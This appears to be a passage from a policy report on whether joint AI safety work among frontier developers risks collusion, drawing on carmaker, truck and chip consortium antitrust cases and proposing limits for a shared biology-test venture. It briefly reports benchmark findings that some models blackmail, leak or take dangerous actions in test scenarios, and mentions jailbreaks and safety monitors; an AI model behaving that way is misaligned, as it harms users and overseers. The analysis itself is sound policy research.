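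| Microsoft–OpenAI, October 2025 | Licence, cloud services and revenue | Compute thresholds for some Microsoft models | 2030, 2032 or AGI, depending on the right | An expert panel, for AGI only |
| Microsoft–OpenAI, April 2026 | The same | A maximum on revenue payments; thresholds unclear | 2030 for payments, 2032 for the licence | No outside body announced |

The safety arrangements lack caps partly because of what they do, since limiting the number of jailbreak warnings would make nobody safer. The missing end dates are harder to explain this way, because companies could review and renew an exchange of warnings every two years without interrupting it. A review date would matter most for the forum and the planned authority, which have the broadest scope and the most reason to build up permanent staff.

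### Do safety bodies exclude smaller rivals?

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate", according to The Straits Times.

aicentral explains how exclusion could work. A company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may pass it. Tests could also exclude companies without any bad faith, because a fixed cost weighs more on a small company. If a required test cost $2 million, it would take 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company that earned $10 billion a year, but 2 per cent of the revenue of one that earned $100 million.

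Developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, also worry that a standard might require them to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model, which they cannot do once copies are on other people's computers. 李 reports fears that the Standards Authority could exclude such developers from setting standards. The working group expected to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round of assessments. This would spare them the early costs, but they could later have to meet thresholds that their competitors had chosen.

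The critics also point to ownership ties among the forum's members. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, own stakes in Anthropic, so every member except Meta has a financial link to at least one other. The Anthropic stake added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to aicentral. Such links can weaken the incentive to compete, as with GM and Toyota.

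Supporters reply that only the leading developers have the knowledge and equipment the work requires. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose proposal in July led to the plan for the authority, argued that industry would have to provide most of the money for the body to attract first-rate engineers and pay for large-scale tests. Felstead and Lawfare also worry about deterring joint safety work. A body that included only the leaders would still cover the models most likely to be dangerous.

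The forum's entry rules partly support each side. A member must have a model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A developer six months behind the leaders could meet that standard, so membership is not limited to the founders. But applicants must also show that they can build or deploy such models at scale, support outside safety research and make payments for at least three years. A university laboratory or a small company that adapts other developers' models would probably not qualify.

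Barnett offers a more general reason to doubt that today's leaders can entrench themselves. Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones but lost their positions within a few years of the iPhone's release. The comparison suggests that size alone does not protect a leader, but it does not answer Gomez's complaint, because Nokia and BlackBerry did not jointly decide which tests Apple's phone had to pass.

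There is little evidence that joint safety bodies have excluded other developers. aicentral names no developer that has lost sales or delayed a model because of one, and the authority that most worries critics has not opened yet. The more immediate disadvantage for outsiders is that they do not receive the warnings members share. If a small developer never hears of a jailbreak known to all six members, its users will stay exposed for longer, and it may look careless compared with its larger rivals.

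The forum plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. That would reduce the disadvantage for some of them, but they would join an agreement whose terms six larger companies had already settled, and the smallest developers would have to wait.

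## Does cooperation confined to one subject stay confined?

Cooperation can harm competition even when it stays within its subject. Two groups of carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust, and competition authorities accused both of then agreeing on when to install the technology or how well it should work. Statistical studies of American research joint ventures suggest that some partners competed less in selling their products, although that evidence is indirect. The members of the chip consortium SEMATECH, by contrast, narrowed their joint work because they did not want to help their rivals.

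### Smog devices in the United States

American carmakers started working together on pollution control after the discovery in the early 1950s that cars were a major cause of smog. In July 1955 they agreed to license their patents on pollution-control devices to each other and exchange all their technical data on the devices. A subcommittee of their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, directed the exchange. Judge Real wrote in a later group of lawsuits (*In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, 1973) that the companies had also agreed not to publish development data or offer a device to the public unless all of them consented.

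Sharing patents reduced the reward for inventing a better device, because competitors could use it too. The need for consent had a stronger effect, since it let the slowest company hold back the rest. Each carmaker may also have had a reason to wait for the others, because once one company had fitted a device to its cars, regulators could more easily require it of everyone.

The DOJ sued the association, GM, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors in 1969, alleging they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing the devices and in buying patents from outsiders. A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. The companies settled, and Curtis (1970) approved the consent decree in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*. He thought the decree gave the government almost everything it could have won at trial, and that its case, which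 rested on a "novel and unadjudicated theory", might have failed.

The decree in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* barred the four carmakers and their association from sharing confidential information on emission-control technology, according to the summary published with Curtis (1982). It also barred them from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. These rules were stricter than those the FTC later wrote for GM and Toyota, which allowed engineers to discuss the joint car.

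An appendix to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) lists the carmakers' old technical papers, and the list suggests why the government wanted to limit such exchanges. On 17 December 1968, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, GM and International Harvester each gave a joint panel a paper on emission controls for 1970 models. It is unclear from the titles how detailed the papers were, but they concerned future products, so each company could learn whether a competitor planned to do more than it did itself.

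States and cities sued the carmakers separately and alleged specific delays. One involved positive crankcase ventilation, a device that sends polluting gases from the crankcase back into the engine to burn. The plaintiffs claimed that carmakers could have installed it by the 1960 model year but waited until 1961 in California and 1963 in the rest of the country. They also claimed that an improved, closed version was ready by the 1961 model year, but that carmakers did not install it nationwide until 1968.

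The carmakers replied that they would have had more failures if each had worked alone. Real was unimpressed by their joint results and wrote that some of them had used the agreement for selfish aims. He still dismissed 34 lawsuits, because the plaintiffs wanted the companies to fit devices to old cars at their own expense, which he considered a remedy for a public nuisance rather than for lost competition. He assumed for his ruling that the carmakers had agreed to delay, so he never decided whether they had.

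The plaintiffs told the court in 1973 that the carmakers were by then "competing like crazy" on pollution control. This is some evidence that the decree worked, especially as it came from the carmakers' opponents. However, the Clean Air Act of 1970 also required steep cuts in emissions, which would have pushed the companies to compete in any case.

### How the smog decree ended

In August 1981 the DOJ and the carmakers agreed not to renew the decree. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the department had not followed the legal procedure for changing a settlement. Curtis let the group join the case because the government and the companies might not represent its interests. In November he set the agreement aside, ruling that the DOJ should have published a statement explaining the change and discussing alternatives, then asked for public comments.

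A year later the court approved a weaker decree. It still prohibited the carmakers from agreeing to delay devices or to restrict each other's decisions about when to install them. But it contained no general ban on exchanging technical information, and it expressly allowed lawful joint research. The companies could also submit joint statements to regulators, as long as they did not agree to withhold individual ones.

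The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California replaced the old ban with a requirement that the carmakers send certain agreements to the DOJ when they signed them, including agreements to restrict publicity about research and to license patents that a company had not yet acquired. The DOJ could inspect the companies' records and interview their staff. Its silence about an agreement did not count as approval.

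The new decree expired automatically after five years, in November 1987. An end date can therefore remove a safeguard as well as a joint project. If the authority and the companies both want a safeguard to end, no party to the case has a reason to defend it. When this happened in 1981, only an outside group defended the safeguard.

### Diesel exhaust in the European Union

The European Commission distinguished more clearly between acceptable and unacceptable technical cooperation in its decision of 8 July 2021 on diesel cars. The decision concerned BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche. Their engineers had met regularly to develop a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue.

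A car that injects more AdBlue can clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. A 16-litre tank lasts 16,000 kilometres if the car uses one litre per 1,000 kilometres, but only 8,000 if it uses two. Carmakers that agree on tank size and the distance between refills therefore also limit how thoroughly their cars can clean their exhaust.

The companies agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and ranges and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue their cars would use on average. The Commission found that between June 2009 and October 2014 they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although all of them had the technology to do so. This conduct broke Article 101 even without discussions about prices.

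The Commission accepted three other parts of their cooperation: a standard shape for the tank's filler opening, discussions of quality standards for AdBlue, and joint development of a software platform for dosing it. These made the system easier to build or use but left each company free to decide how clean its cars would be.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent because this was its first cartel decision based only on technical development. All the companies settled and admitted their part, so no court tested the Commission's distinction in this case.

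AI developers could use the same distinction. They could agree on a file format for test results, quality standards for test questions and software that runs the tests. But if they agreed not to test more thoroughly than the law requires, they would be doing what the carmakers did with AdBlue. A scope clause limited to the words "biology tests" would permit both. To prevent the harmful agreement, the clause would also have to specify what the parents may do together, such as write and run the tests, and leave each parent to decide how much further testing to do.

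### Truck makers and California

In July 2023 four truck makers signed the Clean Truck Partnership with California's air pollution regulator. The four, Daimler Truck, International, PACCAR and Volvo, make about 99 per cent of the heavy trucks sold in the United States. They promised to follow the state's emission rules, with some changes that the regulator granted. The rules required a certain share of the trucks they sold to be zero-emission, and set strict limits on emissions from the rest.

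The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding The Clean Truck Partnership Investigation* (2025) raised three objections. All the main competitors had signed a single document, so one truck maker might have tried to enforce the limits against another. They had promised to comply even if a court ruled that California lacked authority to impose the rules, a promise FTC staff called the "Dead Hand Provision". Voters also had no obvious way to change a contract that their regulator had signed.

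US antitrust law normally lets a state restrict competition if the state sets a clear policy and supervises it. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that blocked California's rules. The FTC argued that if the companies' promises had survived, they would have amounted to an agreement between competitors to reduce output, without any regulation to support it.

The FTC closed the investigation in August 2025 without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. The truck makers stated in writing that none had ever tried to enforce the partnership, and that each would sell trucks without regard to the partnership's limits. They also promised not to sign another state agreement that fixed output or emissions and let competitors enforce it, or that contained a Dead Hand Provision.

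The case is weak evidence of spillover. The limits were in the agreement from the start, so the FTC was not describing a technical project that later became a restraint. The FTC also relied mainly on general evidence that California's rules had reduced supply and raised prices, which does not show that signing jointly made these effects worse. Each company might have followed the same rules if it had signed alone.

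The form of the agreement still matters for AI. Suppose a state required developers to wait 90 days before releasing a powerful model. If the developers jointly promised to keep waiting even after a court struck the law down, they would lose much of the protection the law had given them.

### Do research partners also compete less on sales?

Joint research could help competitors collude on prices or output. It gives them shared assets, which one partner can threaten to withdraw if another undercuts it. Shared results can also make their costs more alike, which makes it easier to agree on a price. And a company can use a joint project to signal that it prefers cooperation to a price war.

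Proven cartels are a poor guide to how often cooperation spreads into collusion, because successful cartels stay hidden. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, therefore looked for indirect signs in companies' market shares. Partners should produce more and win customers from outsiders if joint research only makes them more efficient, but should produce less to raise the price, and lose some customers to outsiders, if they collude.

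Partners may do both at once, so the change in market share depends on which effect is larger. In the simplest case, *K* identical partners have a constant cost of *c* per unit and sell at a price of *p*, and their joint research saves them *s* per unit. If they also begin to set their output together, they will produce less than before when

*s* < (*K* − 1)(*p* − *c*)

For example, two partners that sell at $100 and have costs of $80 per unit would have to save more than $20 per unit before their output grew. Four such partners would have to save more than $60. A falling market share therefore indicates that collusion has outweighed any savings, but a rising share does not prove that the partners are competing.

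The study covered 785 ventures registered under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act or its predecessor between 1985 and 1999. Duso and colleagues matched about 1,000 of the participants to financial data and compared them with companies in the same industries that had joined no venture. They controlled for factors including each company's earlier market share and research spending. Successful companies may be more likely to join ventures, so Duso and colleagues also used past patents and company size to predict which companies would join.

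The study also measured how many of its direct competitors a company met across all its ventures. In 1999, for instance, the oil company Chevron met at most five competitors in any one venture but nine of its 31 competitors in total, a network covering 29 per cent of them. The study divided these networks into the smallest quarter, the middle half and the largest quarter.

| Participation | Change in market share over three years, in percentage points | Reported significance |
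|---|---|---|
| Any research venture | +0.2 | Not significant |
| Ventures without direct competitors | +3.4 | 5% level |
| Ventures with at least one direct competitor | −0.2 | Not significant |
| Small network of competitors (average coverage 2%) | +0.4 | Not significant |
| Medium network (9%) | −0.9 | 10% level |
| Large network (39%) | −2.8 | 5% level |

The average venture between competitors thus had no clear effect, but companies in large networks lost market share. The loss was substantial relative to their average share of 16 per cent. Duso and colleagues estimated that the effect became harmful once a network covered more than 18 per cent of a company's competitors. Of the 678 companies that joined ventures with competitors, 198 exceeded this threshold at some point. In the version published in an economics journal, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014) also attributed the harm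 to large networks of competitors.

Large networks might instead lose market share because they are badly run. To check this, the study examined large networks of non-competing companies and found that their members gained market share. The comparison helps, but it depends on competitors being no harder to manage than other partners. Competitors have more to hide from each other, so a joint project between them could fail for reasons unrelated to collusion.

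Some of the estimates are also imprecise. The gain of 3.4 points for ventures without competitors has a standard error of 2.0, so it is significant only at the 10 per cent level in the usual two-sided test. The 18 per cent threshold is also significant only at that level. The study also used broad official industry categories, with a median of 34 companies per category, many of which may not compete with each other. Earlier research on American chipmakers by Gugler and Siebert found that joint ventures raised market shares by about half a percentage point.

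### What happened when collusion became riskier?

*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2022) uses a change in American law as a natural experiment. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began giving automatic immunity to the first company to report a cartel it belonged to, provided no investigation had begun, and protected the company's cooperating staff too. In 1994 the department extended the offer to individuals who came forward on their own.

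Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Each cartel member now had more reason to fear that another would confess first. The change did not make joint research less useful, so companies that wanted only research should have kept joining ventures as before. If companies joined less often after the change, some of them had probably valued the opportunity to collude.

Sovinsky examined American ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 and estimated how likely a company was to join each one. The estimates accounted for the company's size, cash, research spending and previous ventures. They also accounted for the combined market power of the venture's members, measured on a scale from near zero to 1, where 1 meant that every company in the industry belonged.

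The likelihood of joining a research joint venture fell by an average of 41 per cent among makers of computers and chips, 34 per cent in telecommunications and 33 per cent in oil refining. An earlier draft of *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* put the average fall at 30 per cent. The results depend heavily on how one defines a market, and range from 21 to 90 per cent for computers and chips. In the computer industry, the fall was greater for ventures whose members had more market power, as one would expect if collusion was part of the reason for joining.

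These percentages describe changes in small probabilities. For the broad category of computer and electronics makers, the chance that a company would join a given venture fell by only about 0.3 percentage points. A fall of 41 per cent also does not mean that 41 per cent of ventures were cartels, because a venture with a real research purpose could still have lost a member that would not have joined without the chance to collude.

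Other events could explain part of the decline. The leniency rules changed for every company at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Telecommunications companies responded to the 1993 change, but the computer and oil industries responded only after 1994. Sovinsky suggests telecommunications companies were more alert because regulators were already watching them, which is plausible but hard to test. But Congress also widened legal protection for joint ventures in 1993, which should have encouraged companies to join more of them, so the decline is more striking.

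Innocent companies might also have become more cautious. If a partner could win immunity by reporting a suspicious conversation, a company lawyer could reasonably advise against any avoidable meeting with competitors. And the study counts only ventures that companies registered with the government, while some companies might have continued to do research together without registering it.

The studies of market shares and leniency use different methods and support the same conclusion, but they rely on much of the same data. A laboratory experiment by Suetens (2008), which both cite, also found that cooperation on research made it easier for participants to collude on prices. Together, this evidence makes it likely that some research ventures reduced competition, but it does not identify which ones or show whether a cap or an end date would have helped.

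Some ventures included companies that later fixed prices. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines, while Micron avoided a fine by asking for leniency. Sovinsky notes that these companies had belonged to various research ventures, including SEMATECH. But this does not show that they arranged prices in those ventures, since large chipmakers had many other occasions to meet.

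### SEMATECH

Fourteen American chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987, when Japanese companies were taking over much of the market for memory chips. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the US Defense Department paid half. Each member contributed 1 per cent of its chip sales, up to $15 million. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and its members remained free to do their own research.

SEMATECH's members narrowed the subject of their cooperation themselves. Its founders had planned to develop complete manufacturing processes together, but companies that thought their methods were better than their competitors' did not want to share them. SEMATECH therefore turned to helping the suppliers of chipmaking equipment improve their machines, which all the members could then buy.

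Self-interest of this kind can prevent cooperation from spreading, but it protects the companies more reliably than the public. A company will guard a secret that gives it an advantage over its partners, but that motive doesn't stop it from joining an agreement that benefits them all at their customers' expense, such as a shared limit on how well their products clean exhaust. SEMATECH's narrower work also drew objections from outsiders such as T. J. Rodgers, the head of the smaller chipmaker Cypress Semiconductor, who complained that members received early access to new equipment.

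Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared the research spending of SEMATECH's members, as a share of sales, with that of other American chipmakers before and after the consortium began. They estimated that the members together spent about $300 million a year less on research than they would have without the consortium.

If SEMATECH had mainly made companies pay for research that they would otherwise have left to others, their spending should have risen. Their spending fell instead, which suggests that they used the consortium to avoid paying for the same work several times. But the estimate covers only spending, so it does not show whether the members gave up duplicate experiments or useful alternatives.

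The biology-test venture could have a similar effect. Suppose three developers each spend $20 million a year on biology tests, then replace this work with a joint project that costs $30 million. Their total spending would fall by half. That would be a clear gain if all three had been running the same tests. But if each had been catching dangers the others missed, the public could be worse off, even though the joint project was larger than any of the three it replaced.

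### Which conditions went with spillover?

None of these arrangements had all three limits, as the GM-Toyota venture did.

| Arrangement | Scope | Cap | End date | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American smog agreement, 1955 | Pollution-control devices | None reported | None reported | None reported before the government's investigation |
| European diesel cooperation | Exhaust cleaning with AdBlue | None on the joint work | None reported | None before Daimler came forward |
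| Clean Truck Partnership, 2023 | Truck emissions in California | On the truck makers' own sales, not on a joint project | None reported | State regulator |
| Registered research ventures, 1985–2001 | The research described in each notice | The law required none | The law required none | Notice to the DOJ and FTC |
| SEMATECH, 1987 | Methods and equipment for making chips | On each member's fee only | None for the consortium; federal funding ended in 1996 | Defense Department, as a funder |

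The cases are also a biased sample. Authorities investigate cooperation that looks harmful, and nobody keeps a similar record of engineers who met for years and discussed only their agreed subject. So the conditions the harmful cases share are clues to what causes spillover, but they cannot show how often it happens.

Most of the harmful cases involved nearly all the important competitors. Four carmakers dominated American production in the 1950s and 1960s, and the four truck makers had almost the entire market. Agreements are easier to reach and keep in such markets because few companies must agree and few outsiders can take their customers. The estimates by Duso and colleagues fit this pattern. If there were ten frontier developers, each parent of the biology-test venture would meet two of its nine competitors there, or 22 per cent. Each of the Frontier Model Forum's six members would meet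 five of nine, or 56 per cent. Both figures exceed the study's threshold of 18 per cent, but that threshold was estimated from much larger industries and may not apply to AI.

How close the work was to the product mattered in both exhaust cases. The engineers were working on a part of the car, so they could hardly discuss the technology without learning what their competitors planned to sell. SEMATECH worked on equipment, which was further from the chips its members made. In a joint AI safety test, agreeing on the passing mark brings the parent companies much closer to the product than agreeing only on the questions.

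Repeated contact gave companies more chances to move from one topic to the next. The European engineers met for years, and the American carmakers had standing panels on subjects from fuel systems to exhaust measurement. A fixed term would limit meetings within one venture, but Chevron's example shows that companies can meet in several ventures. A 24-month limit would achieve little if the same people started a new project each time one ended, so an authority would need to consider all the parent companies' joint projects together.

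Outside checks were weak in both exhaust cases while the conduct was going on. The carmakers' own association ran the American exchange, and the European Commission learned of the AdBlue agreement from a participant. A regulator was involved in the truck makers' case, but it was a party to the agreement and wanted the limits, so it was poorly placed to protect competition.

Daimler and Micron revealed their cartels because doing so spared them large fines. This leniency gives one participant a reason to report the others, which the logs that GM and Toyota kept did not. It works less well when nobody thinks the agreement is wrong. Engineers who believe that a joint delay makes the world safer may see no reason to confess to it, and may even announce it publicly.

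## Can joint safety work be separated from joint capability work?

Only some joint safety work can be separated from capability work. Developers can agree on security standards or a common form for reporting incidents without teaching each other much about building better models. Tests for dangerous capabilities reveal more, and developing methods for training models to follow instructions is often capability work itself. A scope clause that permits "safety research" would cover all of these.

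### Why "safety research" is too broad

The GM-Toyota order specified which car the joint venture could make, so an inspector could have walked through the plant and seen whether it was making anything else. A limit to safety research is harder to define, because the same experiment can make a model safer, more useful or both.

A joint venture's contract could define safety work by its purpose. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the idea that a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many safety researchers would probably accept this definition, although in practice the field treats some of the work it covers as marginal. The definition would exclude very little. For example, a project to reduce errors in a model's medical advice would qualify, even though it would also give the parent companies a better product to sell.

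Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a well-known example of safety work that also improves capability. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but it also teaches them to follow instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites RLHF as a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning that it also improves performance.

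### Are more capable models safer?

There would be little point in separating safety work from capability work if safety simply followed from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first large attempt to measure the connection. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score accounted for about 71 per cent of it.

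They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the capability ranking with each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
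| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, score higher on such a benchmark and advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing".

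The last row is directly relevant to the biology-test venture. Its benchmark counts wrong answers about hazardous biology as safe, so the strong negative correlation means that the more capable models knew more of the answers. A joint test of the same kind would also show each parent how good its rivals' models were at biology.

Even the choice of formula can matter. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. A common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

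Brier score = calibration error + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that are correct at a given level of confidence, and a lower score is better. Suppose one model always reports 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time, while another always reports 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because the first model is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. A clause that permitted "calibration research" would allow the parents to work on improving either measure.

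Later studies have mostly found a weaker connection. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that did better on two knowledge exams also completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). But they were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (−0.44) and hardly better at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). Across about 40 models, the last two correlations were −0.16 and 0.34, with wide margins of error. Small samples can be very misleading here. The correlation between two of the paper's safety tests was −0.64 across seven models and 0.02 across 18.

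Newer models show a similar pattern on *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in everyday situations. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models, was among the most inclined to take dangerous actions, though Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less inclined to. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports that several found early evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

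Which developer built a model seems to make a large difference to how safely it behaves. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail scenarios and more than half in the jailbreak tests. This does not prove that the developers' safety methods caused the difference. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training for safe behaviour reduced vulnerability far more than general capability gains would predict. Some developers may therefore know things about safety that others could learn.

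All these studies compare finished models. They give good reason to think that safety needs work of its own, but they do not measure whether that work also makes models more capable. Finding that out requires looking at what the parents would exchange.

### What could rivals learn from each kind of work?

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas in which rival states, such as the United States and China, might work together on AI safety. They considered whether cooperation could advance AI in general, help one rival in particular, expose secrets or create an opening for sabotage. They judged shared protocols and verification less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it.

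The ratings come from reasoning and examples, not measured leaks. Companies also differ from states because they want to keep release dates and customers secret and must obey competition law. The analysis is still a useful starting point for classifying the work a joint venture might do, although it does not rate interpretability or training methods.

**Incident reports** describe a failure or a near-miss. A rival that reads one mainly learns about a flaw, which helps it protect its own model but not make it more capable. The exception is a report on an unreleased model, which can reveal a new ability. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an "incident" and common rules on what to report to whom. The developers could write both without exchanging secrets. Reports would lead to coordination on releases only if one company's incident obliged the others to stop.

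**Security** work protects a model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone who copies them has the model. The parents could agree on standards for secure hardware, and on ways for an outsider to check a company's protections without seeing the weights, while each kept its own defences confidential. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Those early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

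**Monitoring** means using software to watch for misuse or dangerous actions by the model. Bucknall and colleagues think jointly evaluating such software avoids the main risks of jointly evaluating models. The records that developers use to build a monitor are more sensitive, because they can show what customers do with a model. They also contain the model's answers, which a rival could use as training data. A reliable monitor has commercial value too, since a developer that trusts it can give its AI agents more freedom.

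**Tests for dangerous capabilities** need more care, because elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance, can also improve products. Telling a model to "think step by step", an early elicitation technique, significantly improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models. The test can also help a rival by giving its engineers a score to improve. Of the six kinds of work, testing creates the most pressure to agree on releases, because three companies using the same scale would naturally ask what score is too dangerous.

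**Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) suggests using it to find out why RLHF has failed and how to improve it, which could lead directly to a better product. The same survey warns that people could use these tools to remove a model's safeguards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists better elicitation among the possible uses, and treats limiting the risks of such research as an unsolved problem. Researchers also need access to a model's internals. A joint team that studied the parents' own models would see much of what each company most wants to hide, so it would do better to study models that anyone can download.

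**Training methods** that make models follow instructions overlap most with capability. Felstead includes exchanging "alignment methods" among the ways developers could cooperate, and this might well spread good safety techniques quickly. But in the 2024 study, the benchmark for answers that people prefer, a common measure of alignment, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. A joint team could raise such a score just by making models better at ordinary tasks. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that techniques for controlling a model precisely could also help someone who wants to use it for harm. It proposes that every technical paper on alignment include a short assessment of this risk. A joint venture could require a similar assessment before each project that also covers what the parents' product teams could do with the results.

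The classification below extends the analysis by Bucknall and colleagues to companies. The ratings are judgements and depend on the form the work takes.

| Work | Help to rivals' capabilities | Pressure to agree on release or pace | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Low | Low, unless a report obliges others to stop | A standard form without customers' names or release dates |
| Security | Low | Low | Common standards, with outside checks |
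| Monitoring | Low to moderate | Low | Tests on invented records instead of customers' |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Moderate for questions, high for elicitation | High | Shared questions and scoring, with separate decisions on release |
| Interpretability | Moderate to high | Low | Research on openly available models |
| Training methods | High | Moderate, if the parents agree when to adopt a method | Separate work by each parent, published if it is safe to do so |

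### How information barriers work

Where some overlap is unavoidable, the parents can restrict who learns what. In the biology-test venture, this would involve five measures.

The venture would first separate its staff from the people who build the parents' models. Its engineers would have their own offices, computers and managers, and would not attend the parents' product meetings. This addresses the most obvious way for know-how to spread, which is through an engineer who works on both the venture's projects and a parent's models.

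Next, a neutral tester would hold the questions. Each parent would connect its model to a secure system, and the tester would run the questions and collect the answers. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such systems can keep test data private. They also describe a precedent, the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Because the equipment set the limit, the treaty did not rely on observers promising to ignore what they saw. Similarly, the tester's software could record scores without storing a model's full answers, although this would make errors harder to investigate.

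Aggregating results before the tester shares them gives little protection in a small group. If three models have an average score of 50 and a parent knows that its own scored 60, it can calculate that the other two average 45. If one rival also reveals its score, the parent can work out the other's exactly. A single number can also hide a bad test. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.69 on one benchmark, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested. It is therefore better to give each parent detailed results for its own model and nothing about the others.

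Outside lawyers would check anything the parent companies still had to share with each other. Lawyers can recognise a price or a release date, but they may not notice that an innocent-looking instruction makes a model much better at chemistry. They would need a technical reviewer who does not work for any of the parent companies.

Staff who left the venture would have to wait before joining a product team. The right waiting period is hard to choose because a short one would let them bring back techniques that are still valuable, while a long one would discourage good engineers from joining the venture.

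### What is known about leaks between AI companies

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the best public evidence on how knowledge moves between AI companies. FTC staff used their legal powers to obtain internal documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The published version does not identify which company wrote what.

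Staff were a major channel for technical knowledge, and one company described employees who worked inside its partner's teams as "the primary vehicle" for passing it on. Companies also learned from their partners' data. At least one cloud company could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. One cloud company also saw weekly revenue trends and news about its partner's customers. The companies knew about the risk of copying, and one wrote about cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

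These partnerships were meant to transfer technology, so the documents show how knowledge moves when companies don't try to stop it, but not how well a barrier would work. They support making staff separation the first priority, and they suggest that a rule against sharing documents would miss much of the important knowledge transfer. A written ban on training with test outputs also seems worthwhile, because one company had planned to train on its partner's data.

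Information barriers would not prevent a parent company from relying too heavily on a joint project. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to pay twice for generative AI, given how much they had invested in their partner. In 1984, the FTC similarly feared that GM would stop developing its own small cars.

Competition authorities sometimes accept similar barriers, often called firewalls, as a condition of approving a merger. Firewalls require employees to withhold information that their employer would profit from, and outsiders seldom see a breach. The biology-test venture would have the same weakness if the parent companies employed everyone who enforced its rules, which is another reason to use an independent tester.

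### A draft for the biology-test venture

A scope clause for the three developers could list what the venture may do and exclude everything else:

> The venture may only write, run and score tests of whether an AI model can help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen, and build the software these tests need. It may train or modify a model only to measure its performance on a test, and must then delete the modified copy. It may not set a test result that determines whether a parent trains or releases a model. Each parent may run other tests and decides alone how to act on its results.

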